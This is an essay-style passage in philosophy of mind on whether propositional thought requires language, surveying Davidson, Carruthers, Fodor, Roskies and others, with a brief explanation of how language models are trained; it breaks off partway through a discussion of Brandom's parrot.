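# Does propositional thought require language, and could a language model have it?

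## What does it mean to say that thought requires language?

Philosophers have long asked how far human thinking depends on language, and in recent decades psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists have taken up the question too. Some of them hold that people think in a medium other than English or Mandarin and use language only to pass on the results. Some philosophers hold instead that a creature without a language cannot believe anything. Much of the current debate is over positions between these two. The question now also arises for language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn largely from text and produce fluent text. Whether such a system could think depends partly on what thinking requires. The claim that thought requires language can mean several different things, some of which nearly everyone accepts.

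### Propositional thought, attitudes and concepts

The dispute is about propositional thought, which is thinking that something is the case. If a man on a platform thinks that his train is late, his thought is true if the train is late and false otherwise. An itch or a tune running through his head is neither true nor false. What the man thinks is a proposition, meaning whatever determines the conditions under which his thought is true. Theorists agree on little else about propositions, according to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

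Different states of mind can have the same content. The man may believe that the train is late, fear that it is, or, if he is running late himself, hope that it is. Bertrand Russell called such states "propositional attitudes", and English speakers report them with a that-clause, as in "she believes that p" or "he fears that p". People routinely explain behaviour by citing these attitudes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Mary walks to the refrigerator because she believes that there is orange juice in it and wants to drink some.

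Propositional thoughts also have parts, which are concepts and can recur in other thoughts. Someone who has the concept of a cat can use it to think that the cat is asleep or that cats are mammals. The same concepts can also be combined in different ways. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of the thought that Louise called Abdel and the thought that Abdel called Louise, which have the same parts arranged differently. A system is compositional when the meaning of the whole depends in this way on the parts and their arrangement.

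Pictures and maps also have parts, and people can think with them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the negation of a map is not a map, and it is hard to see what image could amount to the belief that unless the train comes soon, the man will either take a taxi or miss his appointment. So the fact that someone can rotate a shape in her imagination without using words does not by itself show that propositional thought is possible without them.

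Philosophers also disagree about what it is to have a propositional thought. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), the source of much of the present vocabulary, Peter Carruthers takes thoughts to be discrete inner states that have component structure, can be true or false, and cause behaviour and further thoughts. He admits that this is "hugely controversial". Daniel Dennett holds that thinking is nothing more than behaving in ways that others can interpret as thinking. His best-known example is a chess program that, according to a rival designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing inside the program represented that sentence. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of the view that thoughts are inner representations, replied that the program represents positions on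 the board and acts in line with a rule about queens that it never consults. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an animal or a machine and still disagree about whether it thinks.

### Natural language and the language of thought

A natural language is a language that people share and learn from one another, such as English or a sign language. The language of thought, usually called Mentalese, is a hypothetical inner system of sentence-like representations in which, according to its defenders, thinking takes place. William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of such a system around 1323, and Fodor revived the idea in 1975.

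On Fodor's account, a person who believes that whales are mammals has an inner representation with that meaning. It functions as a belief in that she reasons from it and it combines with her desires to produce action. Philosophers say, as shorthand, that this inner sentence is in her "belief box". If she also believes that Moby Dick is a whale, the two inner sentences can together cause a third, that Moby Dick is a mammal. A concept is then roughly a word of Mentalese. These words have no sounds and may have nothing like English prefixes and endings. Defenders sometimes say that thoughts are sentences in the head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the phrase as both helpful and misleading, and adds that sentences can exist in many kinds of media. Inner speech, the silent voice that many people report, belongs instead to natural language,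 because it consists of imagined sentences of English, Polish or whatever the person speaks.

In the claim that thought requires language, "language" means the kind that a child learns from other people and that a stroke can take away. It does not include Mentalese. If it did, Fodor would be a supporter of the claim, but Carruthers (1996), in *Language, Thought and Consciousness*, names him and the psychologist Steven Pinker as leading opponents.

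### Several questions under one slogan

Even with the terms defined, people who say that thought requires language may mean very different things. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, sort the proposals along four dimensions. One is scope. The claim may cover all propositional thought or only certain kinds, such as arithmetic. Another is how much language matters. It might be necessary for the thinking, or it might only make people faster and more accurate.

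The proposals also differ over which features of language thought requires. Some theorists appeal to words and sentence structure, which all natural languages have, so their claims apply to speakers of any language. Others appeal to features that vary between languages, such as whether a language has a word for a given concept or marks a given distinction in its grammar.

The last dimension is timing, since thought may require language only while a mind is developing or in adulthood too. For example, some psychologists propose that children need practice with complement clauses before they can understand that other people have false beliefs. A complement clause is a sentence embedded under a verb like "thinks" or "says". In "Anna thinks that the toy is in the box", the clause "that the toy is in the box" can be false while the whole sentence is true. Researchers test children's understanding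 with a false-belief task, in which the child has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. A theorist could accept that children need this practice and still hold that adults reason about other minds without using language.

The same claim can fall at different points on these scales. For example, the suggestion that people need number words to think of exactly nine things is narrow in scope, involves a strict dependence, and concerns vocabulary more than grammar. It is ambiguous about timing, because counting aloud might give children concepts that they can later use without the words, or they might still think with the words as adults.

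Carruthers addresses that ambiguity by distinguishing a condition for a thought from its vehicle. Hardly anyone could have acquired the concept of an electron without language, so language is a condition for thoughts about electrons. It does not follow that a physicist's thought about electrons is made of English. Language is the vehicle of a thought only if the sentence is itself part of the mental event that carries the content, so that removing the sentence would leave no separate thought behind. Evidence that children's language and reasoning develop together supports the claim that language is a condition for thought, but doesn't bear on whether it is the vehicle.

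He also separates conceptual necessity from facts about human beings. If the concept of thought implies that only language users can think, then the claim holds for apes, Martians and machines as much as for people. If human minds merely happen to use language for certain thoughts, other minds might have the same thoughts by other means. Carruthers makes the second kind of claim, and he explicitly denies that only natural-language grammar could play this role in every possible mind. Fedorenko and colleagues remark that the strongest claims are the easiest to falsify, which is fair for factual claims. One person who reasons well after losing all language, for example, would refute the thesis that human reasoning always uses language. But a philosopher who holds the conceptual claim can accept everything a resourceful ape does and deny that it amounts to thought, so the argument then has to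 be about what thought is.

"Thought requires language" means that language is necessary for thought, not that it is sufficient, and confusing the two matters a great deal for machines. Fedorenko and colleagues test both claims. They ask whether thinking survives when people lose language, and whether people with intact language can lose the ability to reason. A finding that they can would count against the view that command of a language brings reasoning with it, but not against the view that language is one requirement among others. In what follows, a system meets a version of the claim when it satisfies that version's condition for having propositional thought. A system could therefore meet one version by having a language and still fail to think for some other reason.

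### The range of positions

The table follows Carruthers in ordering the positions by strength, from the view that language only transmits thoughts to the view that thought is impossible without language. The conceptual faculty in the sixth row is a system for representing and reasoning about the world, distinct from the system for processing language.

| Position | Claim | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
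| Communicative view | Language carries thoughts between minds, and the thinking itself goes on in another medium. | Fodor and Pinker; Fedorenko and colleagues argue for a similar view |
| Language as source | People acquire many beliefs and some concepts only through language. | Nearly everyone, including holders of the communicative view |
| Language as shaping cognition | Learning one language and not another changes what people attend to and how they reason. | John Lucy, Katherine Nelson, Melissa Bowerman and Stephen Levinson |
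| Language as tool | Words help people to remember and to reason at length, although each single thought can occur without them. | Andy Clark, in the tradition of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky |
| Medium of conscious thought | Conscious propositional thinking takes place in inner speech. | Carruthers in 1996; Keith Frankish holds a related view |
| Medium that joins domains | Human beings need natural-language sentences to combine the results of separate conceptual faculties into one thought. | Carruthers in 2002; Steven Mithen; Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues |
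| Medium of all human conceptual thought | As a matter of fact, all human conceptual thinking takes place in natural language. | Dennett, the linguist Derek Bickerton and many social scientists |
| Conceptual necessity | Nothing that lacks a language could have propositional thoughts. | Ludwig Wittgenstein, Donald Davidson, Michael Dummett, John McDowell |

The last row is the strongest version of the claim. On the weaker versions, language is needed to acquire some concepts, supports some reasoning, or carries only some kinds of human thought. The seventh row falls in between because it covers all human conceptual thought, but only as a matter of fact.

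Some of the rows describe compatible views. A defender of the communicative view can accept the second and third, because they concern how minds develop. The cognitive view, in Carruthers's sense, is any view on which language also has a direct role in thinking and reasoning. Clark is a borderline case because he gives language such a role in long stretches of reasoning but agrees with the communicative view about single thoughts.

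Carruthers drew up this classification to argue for one position in it, and that position looks moderate partly because of the ones he puts on either side. His case for taking the middle rows seriously does not depend on the arrangement, though. Many cognitive scientists dismiss those rows because they regard language as a separate system for receiving and sending messages. Carruthers replies that vision is a separate input system too, and people still think with it. When asked what shape the capital letter A encloses, most of us seem to picture the letter and find the triangle in the image. Reasoning might use the language system in the same way. The analogy shows only that this is possible, but that is enough to answer the objection that it is impossible.

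### One thought, eight accounts

An example adapted from Carruthers shows the differences. A woman watches someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room that has one blue wall. She loses her bearings, looks around and thinks that the toy is to the left of the blue wall.

According to Fodor or Pinker, she has this thought in an inner code and puts it into English only if she talks, aloud or to herself. The classical account of speech likewise holds that a speaker starts with a message and then finds the words and grammar for it. The thesis that language is a source of beliefs and concepts adds little here. Someone could have told her where the toy was, but she saw it for herself, and none of the concepts involved is obviously one that people can get only from talk, unlike the concept of a neutrino detector. Lucy would want to know what language she grew up with. He found that speakers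 of Yucatec, a Mayan language in which many more nouns work as "mud" and "water" do in English, see objects as similar more by material than by shape. A Yucatec speaker might therefore notice different things about the toy, but her thought about where it is could still involve no Yucatec.

Clark would be interested in what she does next. Perhaps she mutters "left of the blue wall" as she crosses the room. Carruthers (2012), in *Language in Cognition*, credits Clark with pointing out uses of language such as writing shopping lists and rehearsing remembered instructions. The muttering similarly helps her keep in mind a thought she already has.

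On the view Carruthers held in 1996, when she consciously thinks that the toy is to the left of the blue wall, the sentence she mutters or says silently is part of that thinking. On the version he finds more plausible, she could also have the same thought unconsciously and without English. He recognizes that this is a problem for his view, because if the thought was available anyway, the sentence may be only her means of finding out what she thinks. He answers that some inferences can be made only in symbols that people consciously imagine, with long multiplication as the clearest case. Finding a toy does not seem much like long multiplication, so the example is difficult for his view.

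Suppose that a woman is looking for a toy in a room, and that one of her conceptual faculties deals with geometry and another with the properties of objects. The first can deliver the thought that the toy is where a long wall on the left meets a short wall on the right, and the second the thought that the toy is by the blue wall. Neither can combine the two. Carruthers proposes that the language faculty takes both thoughts as input, turns each into a sentence, and then inserts the adjective from one into an open slot in the other, giving "the toy is where a long wall on the left meets a short *blue* wall on the right." On his view, the woman does not have the combined thought until there is a sentence. The sentence need not be conscious, since it may have words and grammar without any imagined sound. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the classical account of speech for such cases, because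 that account requires the speaker to start from a complete message. Carruthers concedes that he cannot fully explain how the sentence is assembled, but adds that his opponents cannot explain how their inner messages are assembled either. The support for his proposal comes mainly from experiments on how children and adults search rooms of this kind.

Dennett and Bickerton go further and hold that even the two halves depend on language. On their view, a child who cannot yet talk may go to the right wall, but she has no structured thought about it. Dennett would still say that the child thinks, but he would mean that the description fits her behaviour. Davidson applies the restriction to anything without a language, human or not. In Carruthers's brief summary, Davidson's reason is that nobody could attribute exactly this thought to a creature without linguistic behaviour, so the creature has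 no such thought.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple arithmetical units whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. During training, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and an automatic procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these corrections, the network can continue a new text by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Given a description of our room and the words "the toy is to the left of the blue", a competent model will give "wall" a very high probability. To make a prediction, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers and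 transforms them layer by layer. These patterns of activity are its internal representations when they carry information and can affect the output. Researchers examine them with probes, simple classifiers trained to read off a particular piece of information, such as where the toy is. Developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and then by rewarding responses that people or automatic checks rate highly, so that it answers questions and follows instructions rather than just continuing texts. Many current models also learn from images or sound. A text-only model has had neither, nor any bodily interaction with the world, so any information it has about toys and blue walls comes from what people have written.

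## Is belief impossible without language, as Davidson argued?

Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for the strongest version of the claim that thought requires language, in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). His thesis is that a creature cannot have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, unless it can interpret what someone else says. He calls all such attitudes thoughts. In the later essay, he writes that neither a week-old baby nor a snail is a rational creature, and that neither has propositional attitudes. The baby will probably become rational and acquire them if it survives.

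Davidson wants to know what would make any creature rational, and he thinks that language is both necessary and sufficient. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reads him as holding that this is true of propositional attitudes, where the requirement is the ability to speak a language and interpret other speakers. Davidson does not mean that thinking is silent talking or that every thought has a sentence to match it, and he allows that people have thoughts they cannot find words for. He doesn't require two speakers to share a language, provided that each can work out what the other means. Nor is he trying to settle whether particular creatures, such as dolphins or human embryos, are rational.

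### The argument in outline

Davidson's reasoning comes to this:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief, and so understands that what it believes may be false.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

Therefore, a creature that has any propositional attitude has a language.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The first premise is the least controversial. Someone who is glad that a gun is loaded must believe that it is loaded. Even someone who only wonders whether it is loaded must, Davidson says, believe other things, such as that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object. The other two premises connect belief to language, and he knew that they were open to challenge. In "Rational Animals" he puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when he introduces them. Before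 that, he makes some observations about a dog, which offer a separate and weaker case.

### Malcolm's dog

The philosopher Norman Malcolm wanted to show that dogs think, and he described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

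Davidson asks exactly what the dog is supposed to believe. Does it think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the tree the cat climbed last time? Both descriptions fit the oak, but the beliefs would be different, because swapping one description of a thing for another can change whether a report of someone's belief is true. For example, a person can believe that Scott did not write *Waverley* without doubting that Scott is Scott. We can usually find out which description matters to a person by asking. But if a dog's master is also the president of a bank, it is hard to see what could show that the dog believes its master is home rather than that the bank president is.

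We might try to avoid the problem by saying only that the dog thinks, of the oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the oak in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need light and water, and burn. It needn't have any particular one of these, but without a fair number of them, nothing would make its belief a belief about a tree. This is the holism of belief, the view that a belief has its content only through its connections with many others. Davidson also thinks that most of these other beliefs must be true and that they must largely fit together logically, so a creature cannot have just one or two beliefs.

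Davidson argues that an animal's choices alone can't settle what it has in mind. He considers a man who is offered an apple and a pear and takes the apple. The man may prefer apples, or whatever is on his left, or red things to yellow ones, or whichever he saw first. Repeating the test makes some explanations more likely than others, but it doesn't settle when two options count as the same for him. Experimenters generally deal with this by giving instructions in words, so they already rely on their subjects' understanding of language.

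Davidson admits that these considerations "do not constitute an argument". They show that, without speech, the evidence supports many incompatible accounts of an animal's mind equally well. In "Rational Animals" he says they suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language." Hans-Johann Glock, who examined all of Davidson's arguments in a 2000 paper, thinks the considerations about fine grain and holism show that what animals can think is limited, but not that they can't think at all. A dog could have simple thoughts that its behaviour can display, but we distort them a little whenever we report them in English, because our words draw distinctions that the dog doesn't make.

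In *Animals and Rational Agency*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers warns against saying that the dog has a vague belief which all our descriptions fit equally well. A belief has to represent things in one way and not another, so giving that up would mean giving up the claim that the dog has beliefs. He says instead that our descriptions are false. A dog called Attila has no concept of a master or a bank president, but it may have a thought closer to "The one who appears like this is on protectable territory", where "like this" stands for a complex of sights, smells and sounds. Carruthers then imagines a woman, Delia, who sometimes brings Attila food while disguising her looks, so that he knows her only by smell. At other times she disguises her smell and treats him roughly. Attila might come to believe that one person is a source of food and that the other is not. That seems no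 different in kind from believing that Hyde is the murderer and Jekyll isn't.

Ludwig defends our ordinary reports of what a dog believes by comparing them to measurements, a comparison Davidson himself liked. A room's temperature can be 20 degrees on one scale and 68 on another, because the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, but nobody infers that the room has no temperature. Our concepts are related to one another in richer ways than a dog's are, so there may be several acceptable ways of mapping its states onto our sentences. Carruthers and Ludwig disagree about whether "the dog believes that its master is home" is strictly true, but neither thinks that our difficulty in choosing the words shows that the dog has no belief.

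Fodor's language of thought would supply the fine grain directly. If a dog has two inner symbols for the same tree, a belief containing one differs from a belief containing the other, even if no one can tell from outside. This doesn't answer the point about holism, since something must still make an inner symbol mean one thing and not another. Fodor's separate answer to that was that a symbol's meaning depends on its causal connections with things in the world, not on the thinker's other beliefs. The possibility of an inner code shows that if thoughts need a language-like medium, it need not be a language that anyone speaks.

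### Are beliefs there before anyone interprets them?

Carruthers's main objection is that Davidson infers which beliefs exist from which beliefs an interpreter could attribute. How animals represent things may be hard to discover, but that is no reason to deny that they do. How serious this objection is depends on what beliefs are.

Realists hold that beliefs, such as Fodor's inner sentences, are states of a creature that exist whether or not anybody could identify them. Interpretationism, usually associated with Davidson, ties beliefs more closely to the practice of making sense of one another. Roskies (2015) explains in *Davidson on Believers* that, on this view, a creature has beliefs because it is interpretable, and the content of its beliefs is whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as treating beliefs as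 "constructs" of our theories, with "jobs" to do in making people's behaviour intelligible. Interpretationism somewhat weakens the objection, because if no possible evidence could favour the oak over the oldest tree, there may be no further fact about which of them the dog has in mind.

Even so, this would show only that the dog's beliefs are indeterminate. Davidson accepts that human beliefs are also indeterminate to some degree, since more than one interpretation of a speaker can fit all the evidence, but he doesn't conclude that people have no beliefs. Roskies adds that Davidson would attribute beliefs to a person who kept silent, based on what that person did. Animals do many of the same things, so an interpretationist needs a separate reason for not attributing beliefs to them.

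Davidson denies that attitudes reduce to behaviour, and he assumes only that an observer could tell, in suitable conditions, what someone thinks. He also holds that every mental event is a physical event with physical causes and effects, which sounds like realism. Roskies finds this combination uneasy because a realist should want to know what makes belief possible, which is a different question from what would justify us in attributing it. She also doubts that evidence of belief must be a necessary and sufficient condition for it. A rash, for example, is good evidence of Lyme disease, although some patients have no rash and most rashes have other causes.

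Davidson has some support here, though, because the usual case for animal belief is weaker than it looks. We explain what dogs do by citing beliefs and desires, the explanations work, and we often have nothing better. Davidson compares this to a spectator who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and sees one following an aeroplane. The spectator may reasonably suppose that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes that following it is the way to do so. He would be wrong, because the desires and beliefs were those of the engineers. Roger Fellows made a related point in 2000, in defence of the view that animals lack beliefs. He distinguished whether a cat literally believes that there is a mouse in the house from whether it is useful to predict the cat's behaviour as if it did. The usefulness of such predictions does not support the claim that the cat has the belief.

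Fellows goes too far on this last point. A successful explanation is some evidence for what it mentions, especially when no rival does as well. The missile is a poor parallel here because we have a better explanation of how it flies. Davidson grants that animals differ from missiles in this way, and that they behave much more like people. But he is right that the usefulness of attributing beliefs to animals doesn't settle whether they have them. If dogs have beliefs and missiles don't, something must make the difference, and he proposes that it is having the concept of belief.

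### Surprise, and the idea of being wrong

Davidson uses an example to explain why belief should require a concept of belief. A man believes that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. According to Davidson, the man comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, rather than simply going from expecting a coin to expecting none. To do that, he must have the idea of how things are independently of what he believes. A loud bang might startle a creature without this idea, but the creature could not be surprised in this sense. Davidson claims only that a creature with no beliefs about any belief has no beliefs at all, not that every thought comes with a thought about it.

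Davidson disagrees here with Malcolm, who held that a dog can believe that the cat is up the oak but cannot have the thought that it is. Malcolm reserved thoughts in that sense for creatures that are aware of their own awareness, and he agreed that such thoughts need language. Donald Weiss objected that even reflective thought might occur without it. He imagined Arthur, a super-dog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but it stays stiff, even when he tries again more carefully. He stares ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, piles much more wood on the fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's wording assumes what it is supposed to prove, but he agrees that if Arthur really is surprised, then Arthur has reflective thoughts. He therefore accepts that surprise is the right thing to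 look for, and it is at least possible to do so in a creature that cannot speak.

Carruthers sees no reason why a believer must be capable of surprise in Davidson's sense. An animal might treat each of its beliefs as certain until conflicting evidence overwhelmed it, and then replace that belief with another. It would need some way to detect and resolve conflicts, but it wouldn't need to think about its beliefs as such. An example from Ludwig makes the same point about people. Someone sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer and finds a small withered tree. Given what she knows about men and trees, she cannot go on believing that a man was on that spot a few minutes ago, and she can give up that belief by reasoning only about the hillside.

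A defender of Davidson can answer that this takes too much for granted. Any living thing responds differently to different circumstances, and Davidson says that even a snail does so. Training can change these responses, but he compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. None of them learns that it was wrong. A belief must be capable of being mistaken, and if a creature has only a disposition to respond, it is unclear what would make one of its responses a mistake and not just a different response. In *Externalisms*, Davidson writes that thought is objective, in the sense that whether a thought is true generally depends on things independent of us, and that it isn't obvious what makes this possible.

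That is a serious question for anyone who attributes beliefs to animals, but it concerns what makes a state true or false, whereas Davidson's premise is about what the believer understands. A map can be inaccurate without having a concept of accuracy. Davidson could reply that a map is inaccurate only because people use it as a map, and that nobody uses the dog's brain in that way. But the dog uses its brain to find cats, and many philosophers think that this kind of use, together with the evolutionary history behind it, is enough to make an inner state correct or incorrect. If they are right, a creature can be wrong about where the cat is without having any idea of being wrong. Davidson gives little reason to rule this out, and this seems to me the weakest point in his case.

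### What counts as having the concept of belief?

Davidson's argument depends on two premises, that every believer must have the concept of belief and that only a language user can have it. Roskies thinks no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes both premises true.

On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it can recognise that someone else's belief is false. Two-year-olds fail the standard false-belief tasks, which children usually pass at about four. Yet two-year-olds tell us what they want and where they think the ball is, and it would be strange to say that they have no beliefs. Some psychologists think that much younger children can pass if the task does not depend on talking. Roskies replies that the concept then does not require language, so Davidson's argument fails at a different step.

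The undemanding reading requires only some grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. She thinks infants have this grasp, and that this reading is closer to what Davidson meant, given his use of surprise. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched a toy go behind a screen and then saw another join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys.

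An intermediate reading requires the ability to attribute representational states to oneself and to others. In some experiments, low-ranking primates go for food that a dominant animal cannot see and hold back when the dominant animal can see it, so some awareness of what others see seems possible without language. Attributing beliefs may be harder than attributing seeing or knowing. Roskies concedes that there is no compelling evidence that animals do it, so it may require language. But she finds no argument that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to have beliefs of its own.

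| What "concept of belief" means | Does belief require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that others have false beliefs | No, if two-year-olds have beliefs | Disputed |
| Attributing beliefs to oneself and others | Davidson gives no clear reason to think so | Possibly |
| Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | More plausible | No, if infants' reactions show this grasp |

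The argument is invalid if we read the phrase weakly in the premise about belief and strongly in the premise about language, because the premises are then about different things. Reading it this way can make the argument look convincing, but if we keep to one meaning, one of the premises is false or lacks support.

The infant experiments are less decisive than Roskies suggests. Looking longer shows that a baby has registered a mismatch between what it expected and what it sees. A thermostat also registers a mismatch, between its setting and the room's temperature, but few people would say that it grasps the difference between appearance and reality. Davidson could say that the babies are startled rather than surprised. But the more he demands before a creature counts as surprised, the less plausible it is that every believer must be capable of surprise. So Roskies's dilemma still holds, even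 if she has read too much into the looking times.

### Triangulation

Davidson still needs to show that the concept of belief requires language. In "Thought and Talk" he starts with how one person interprets another. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what she takes it to mean and on what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. He can make progress only by assuming that she is mostly right about the world around them. But sometimes the best interpretation is that she has made a mistake, so he has to distinguish between a sentence's being true and her holding it true. He uses the idea of belief to account for the difference. Davidson concludes that we get the idea of belief only from this role in interpreting language.

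Carruthers objects that this begs the question, since we also use the concept of belief to explain what animals and people do without speaking. He also thinks the concept is probably part of an innate understanding of minds, so nobody has to learn it from conversation.

In "Rational Animals" Davidson adds an analogy with surveying. A man bolted to the earth could see an object's direction but could not work out its distance. If he were free to move, he could take a bearing from each end of a line of known length and calculate the distance. Davidson suggests that we get our idea of objectivity in a similar way, from two creatures that each interact with the same object and talk to each other, with language as the line between them. Each can compare the other's view of the object with his own, so both can make sense of the idea that a view of it might be wrong. Davidson admits that this is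 not a proof, because he would have to show that nobody could get the contrast between belief and truth in any other way. He writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this," but adds that he has no idea how else one could get it.

Ludwig suggests two other ways. One thinker can have two points of view by looking at the same thing at different times. The woman on the hillside didn't need a companion to tell her that the man was really a tree. If she has the concept of belief, she can apply it to her own past mistake. A second creature might also provide the contrast without speaking, as the dog at the foot of the oak does for anyone who sees where the cat went. Davidson can't reply that a creature without speech has no point of view to compare with ours, because that is what he is trying to prove. Ludwig also argues that having a concept depends on what a creature can do now rather than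 on its past, so Davidson could show at most that a thinker must be able to communicate, not that it must ever have done so.

Davidson later also used triangulation to explain how thoughts come to be about particular things. If a creature regularly responds in the same way when a cow is present, its response has many causes, including the cow, the light travelling from the cow to the eye, the stimulation of the retina, and the earlier events that brought cows into existence. Something must determine that the thought is about the cow and not one of the other causes. Davidson answers that a second creature also responds to the cow, and each creature responds to the other's response. If we trace the causes of both responses outwards, they meet at the cow. A child learns the word "table" in this way when a teacher responds to the same table and rewards the right sounds.

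According to Ludwig, adding a second creature does not single out one cause. When two people watching the news on television cry out at the same moment, the screen, the signal that reaches the set, the studio and the events on the news are all common causes of their reactions. The viewers' agreement doesn't determine which of these they are thinking about. Likewise, whatever caused the cow is also a common cause of both creatures' responses to it. Roskies objects that, even if the proposal worked, it would be unclear why the two creatures had to talk when they could share an activity or communicate in some other way. Davidson insists that "only communication can provide the concept" of objectivity, because each creature must be aware that the two of them share a world. But he has not shown that only speech could give them that awareness. Triangulation may still describe how children learn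 what words refer to, which is why philosophers have also applied it to language models.

### Infants who are learning to talk

Infants pose an obvious problem for Davidson, who must explain how they learn a language if they have no thoughts until they have one. His view rules out the natural explanation that a child notices a dog, wonders what people call it and concludes that the word is "dog", since it implies that a child with no language can do none of these things.

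Davidson deliberately begins his account of the teacher and the child with causal processes that don't require the child to have thoughts. The child is born disposed to respond to some things in similar ways, and the teacher rewards some of the child's sounds, which then become more frequent. As the child's responses become more complex and more closely connected, they come to count as thoughts, and the earlier exchanges with the teacher help to determine what those thoughts are about. Davidson therefore doesn't need to say that the child suddenly begins to think on a particular day. He allows for borderline cases, although the holism of belief makes the difference between having some beliefs and having none a large one.

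Davidson also admitted that this leaves a gap in our vocabulary. We can describe mindless nature and full-blown thought, he wrote in 1999, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". A Davidsonian can accept everything psychologists learn about what babies notice and remember, and say that the findings belong in this gap. That position is coherent, but the worry is that, as the findings accumulate, refusing to call any of these states beliefs looks increasingly like a decision about how to use the word.

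### The weaker claim that survives

Some interpreters think that Davidson never meant to deny that animals have beliefs, and only doubted that we could know whether they do. Some passages support this reading. In 1987 he wrote that an explanation of the behaviour of monkeys that give alarm cries need not mention beliefs, and added, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs". This fits what he said about the dog, but it is harder to reconcile with his main argument. In "Thought and Talk" he considers the possibility that the lack of adequate evidence is all that one can say against attributing thoughts to creatures without speech. He says he doesn't think so, and argues that only a member of a speech community can have the concept of belief.

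I think that argument fails, but Davidson's observations about the dog still support a weaker claim. The behaviour of a creature without language rarely gives us grounds for attributing one precise thought to it rather than a similar one, and for some thoughts it may give us no grounds at all. Davidson said that without speech it is hard to tell whether a creature has a thought about all cases or only a series of thoughts about particular ones, and hard to attribute conditional thoughts or the hope that everyone is loved by someone. He also thought it absurd to try to find out, without asking, whether someone believes that there is a largest prime number.

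An interpretationist will take this as a limit on what such creatures think. Glock roughly agrees, holding that a dog may think that the cat is up there but cannot think about primes. Realists such as Fodor or Carruthers would see it primarily as a limit on what we can find out. For them, whether a creature without language could have more abstract thoughts depends on what its concepts are like and what it can do with them.

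## Do concepts or reasoning require language?

Davidson linked thought to language through the concept of belief. Michael Dummett, Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and Christopher Gauker reach similar conclusions by asking what it takes to have any concepts at all. José Luis Bermúdez makes the more modest claim that animals can think but cannot reason logically. These claims are easier to test than Davidson's because they imply limits on what a creature without language can do, and psychologists have looked for those limits experimentally.

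### Thoughts tied to the scene

A driver who sees a lorry coming and judges that there is time to overtake is thinking, though probably not in words. Dummett accepts this in *Origins of Analytical Philosophy* (1993) and suggests that the driver's thinking consists of visual images laid over the scene in front of him. He calls such episodes "proto-thoughts" and holds that animals can have them too. But proto-thoughts contain no concepts, and they occur only as part of what the creature is doing at the time. The driver can later remember the lorry and wonder whether he took a stupid risk. On Dummett's view a dog cannot do this, because only language frees thinking from present circumstances.

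Carruthers thinks this badly underrates animals, which can choose allies, compare how quickly different places yield food, and exploit what a rival has failed to notice. Male chimpanzees sometimes set out quietly towards a neighbouring group's territory, apparently to kill males or capture females. A low-ranking male may befriend the second-ranking male over several months, until the two can depose the leader. Images laid over the visible scene could hardly guide a plan that long. But field observations leave some doubt about whether he has a plan, since he might gain a little from each friendly encounter and end up with a powerful ally without having aimed at one. The raids are harder to explain away, because their target is out of sight when the males set off.

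In *No conceptual thought without language* (2003), a reply to Carruthers, Gauker grants that creatures without language "certainly do think" and questions only whether their thinking is conceptual. In *Words and Images* (2011), he argues that they think in images and by comparing things for similarity. A monkey can register that one fruit is more like another fruit than like a stone. That comparison doesn't put the fruit into a kind, because everything resembles everything else to some degree, and the similarities don't determine where the boundary between fruits and other things lies. Gauker thinks that people set such boundaries by using words to make claims to one another.

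However, a monkey that eats one berry and refuses the next is distinguishing between them. Gauker has to explain why this distinction exists only in the monkey's behaviour and not in how the monkey represents berries.

### The parrot that says "red"

For Brandom, having the concept "red" means knowing what follows from calling something red and what would count for or against it. Responding reliably to red things is not enough, just as iron reliably rusts in the wet and nobody thinks it has the concept of wetness. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. It may identify them as reliably as a person does, but on his account it lacks the concept because it doesn't know that scarlet things are red, that red things are coloured, or that something red all over is not green.

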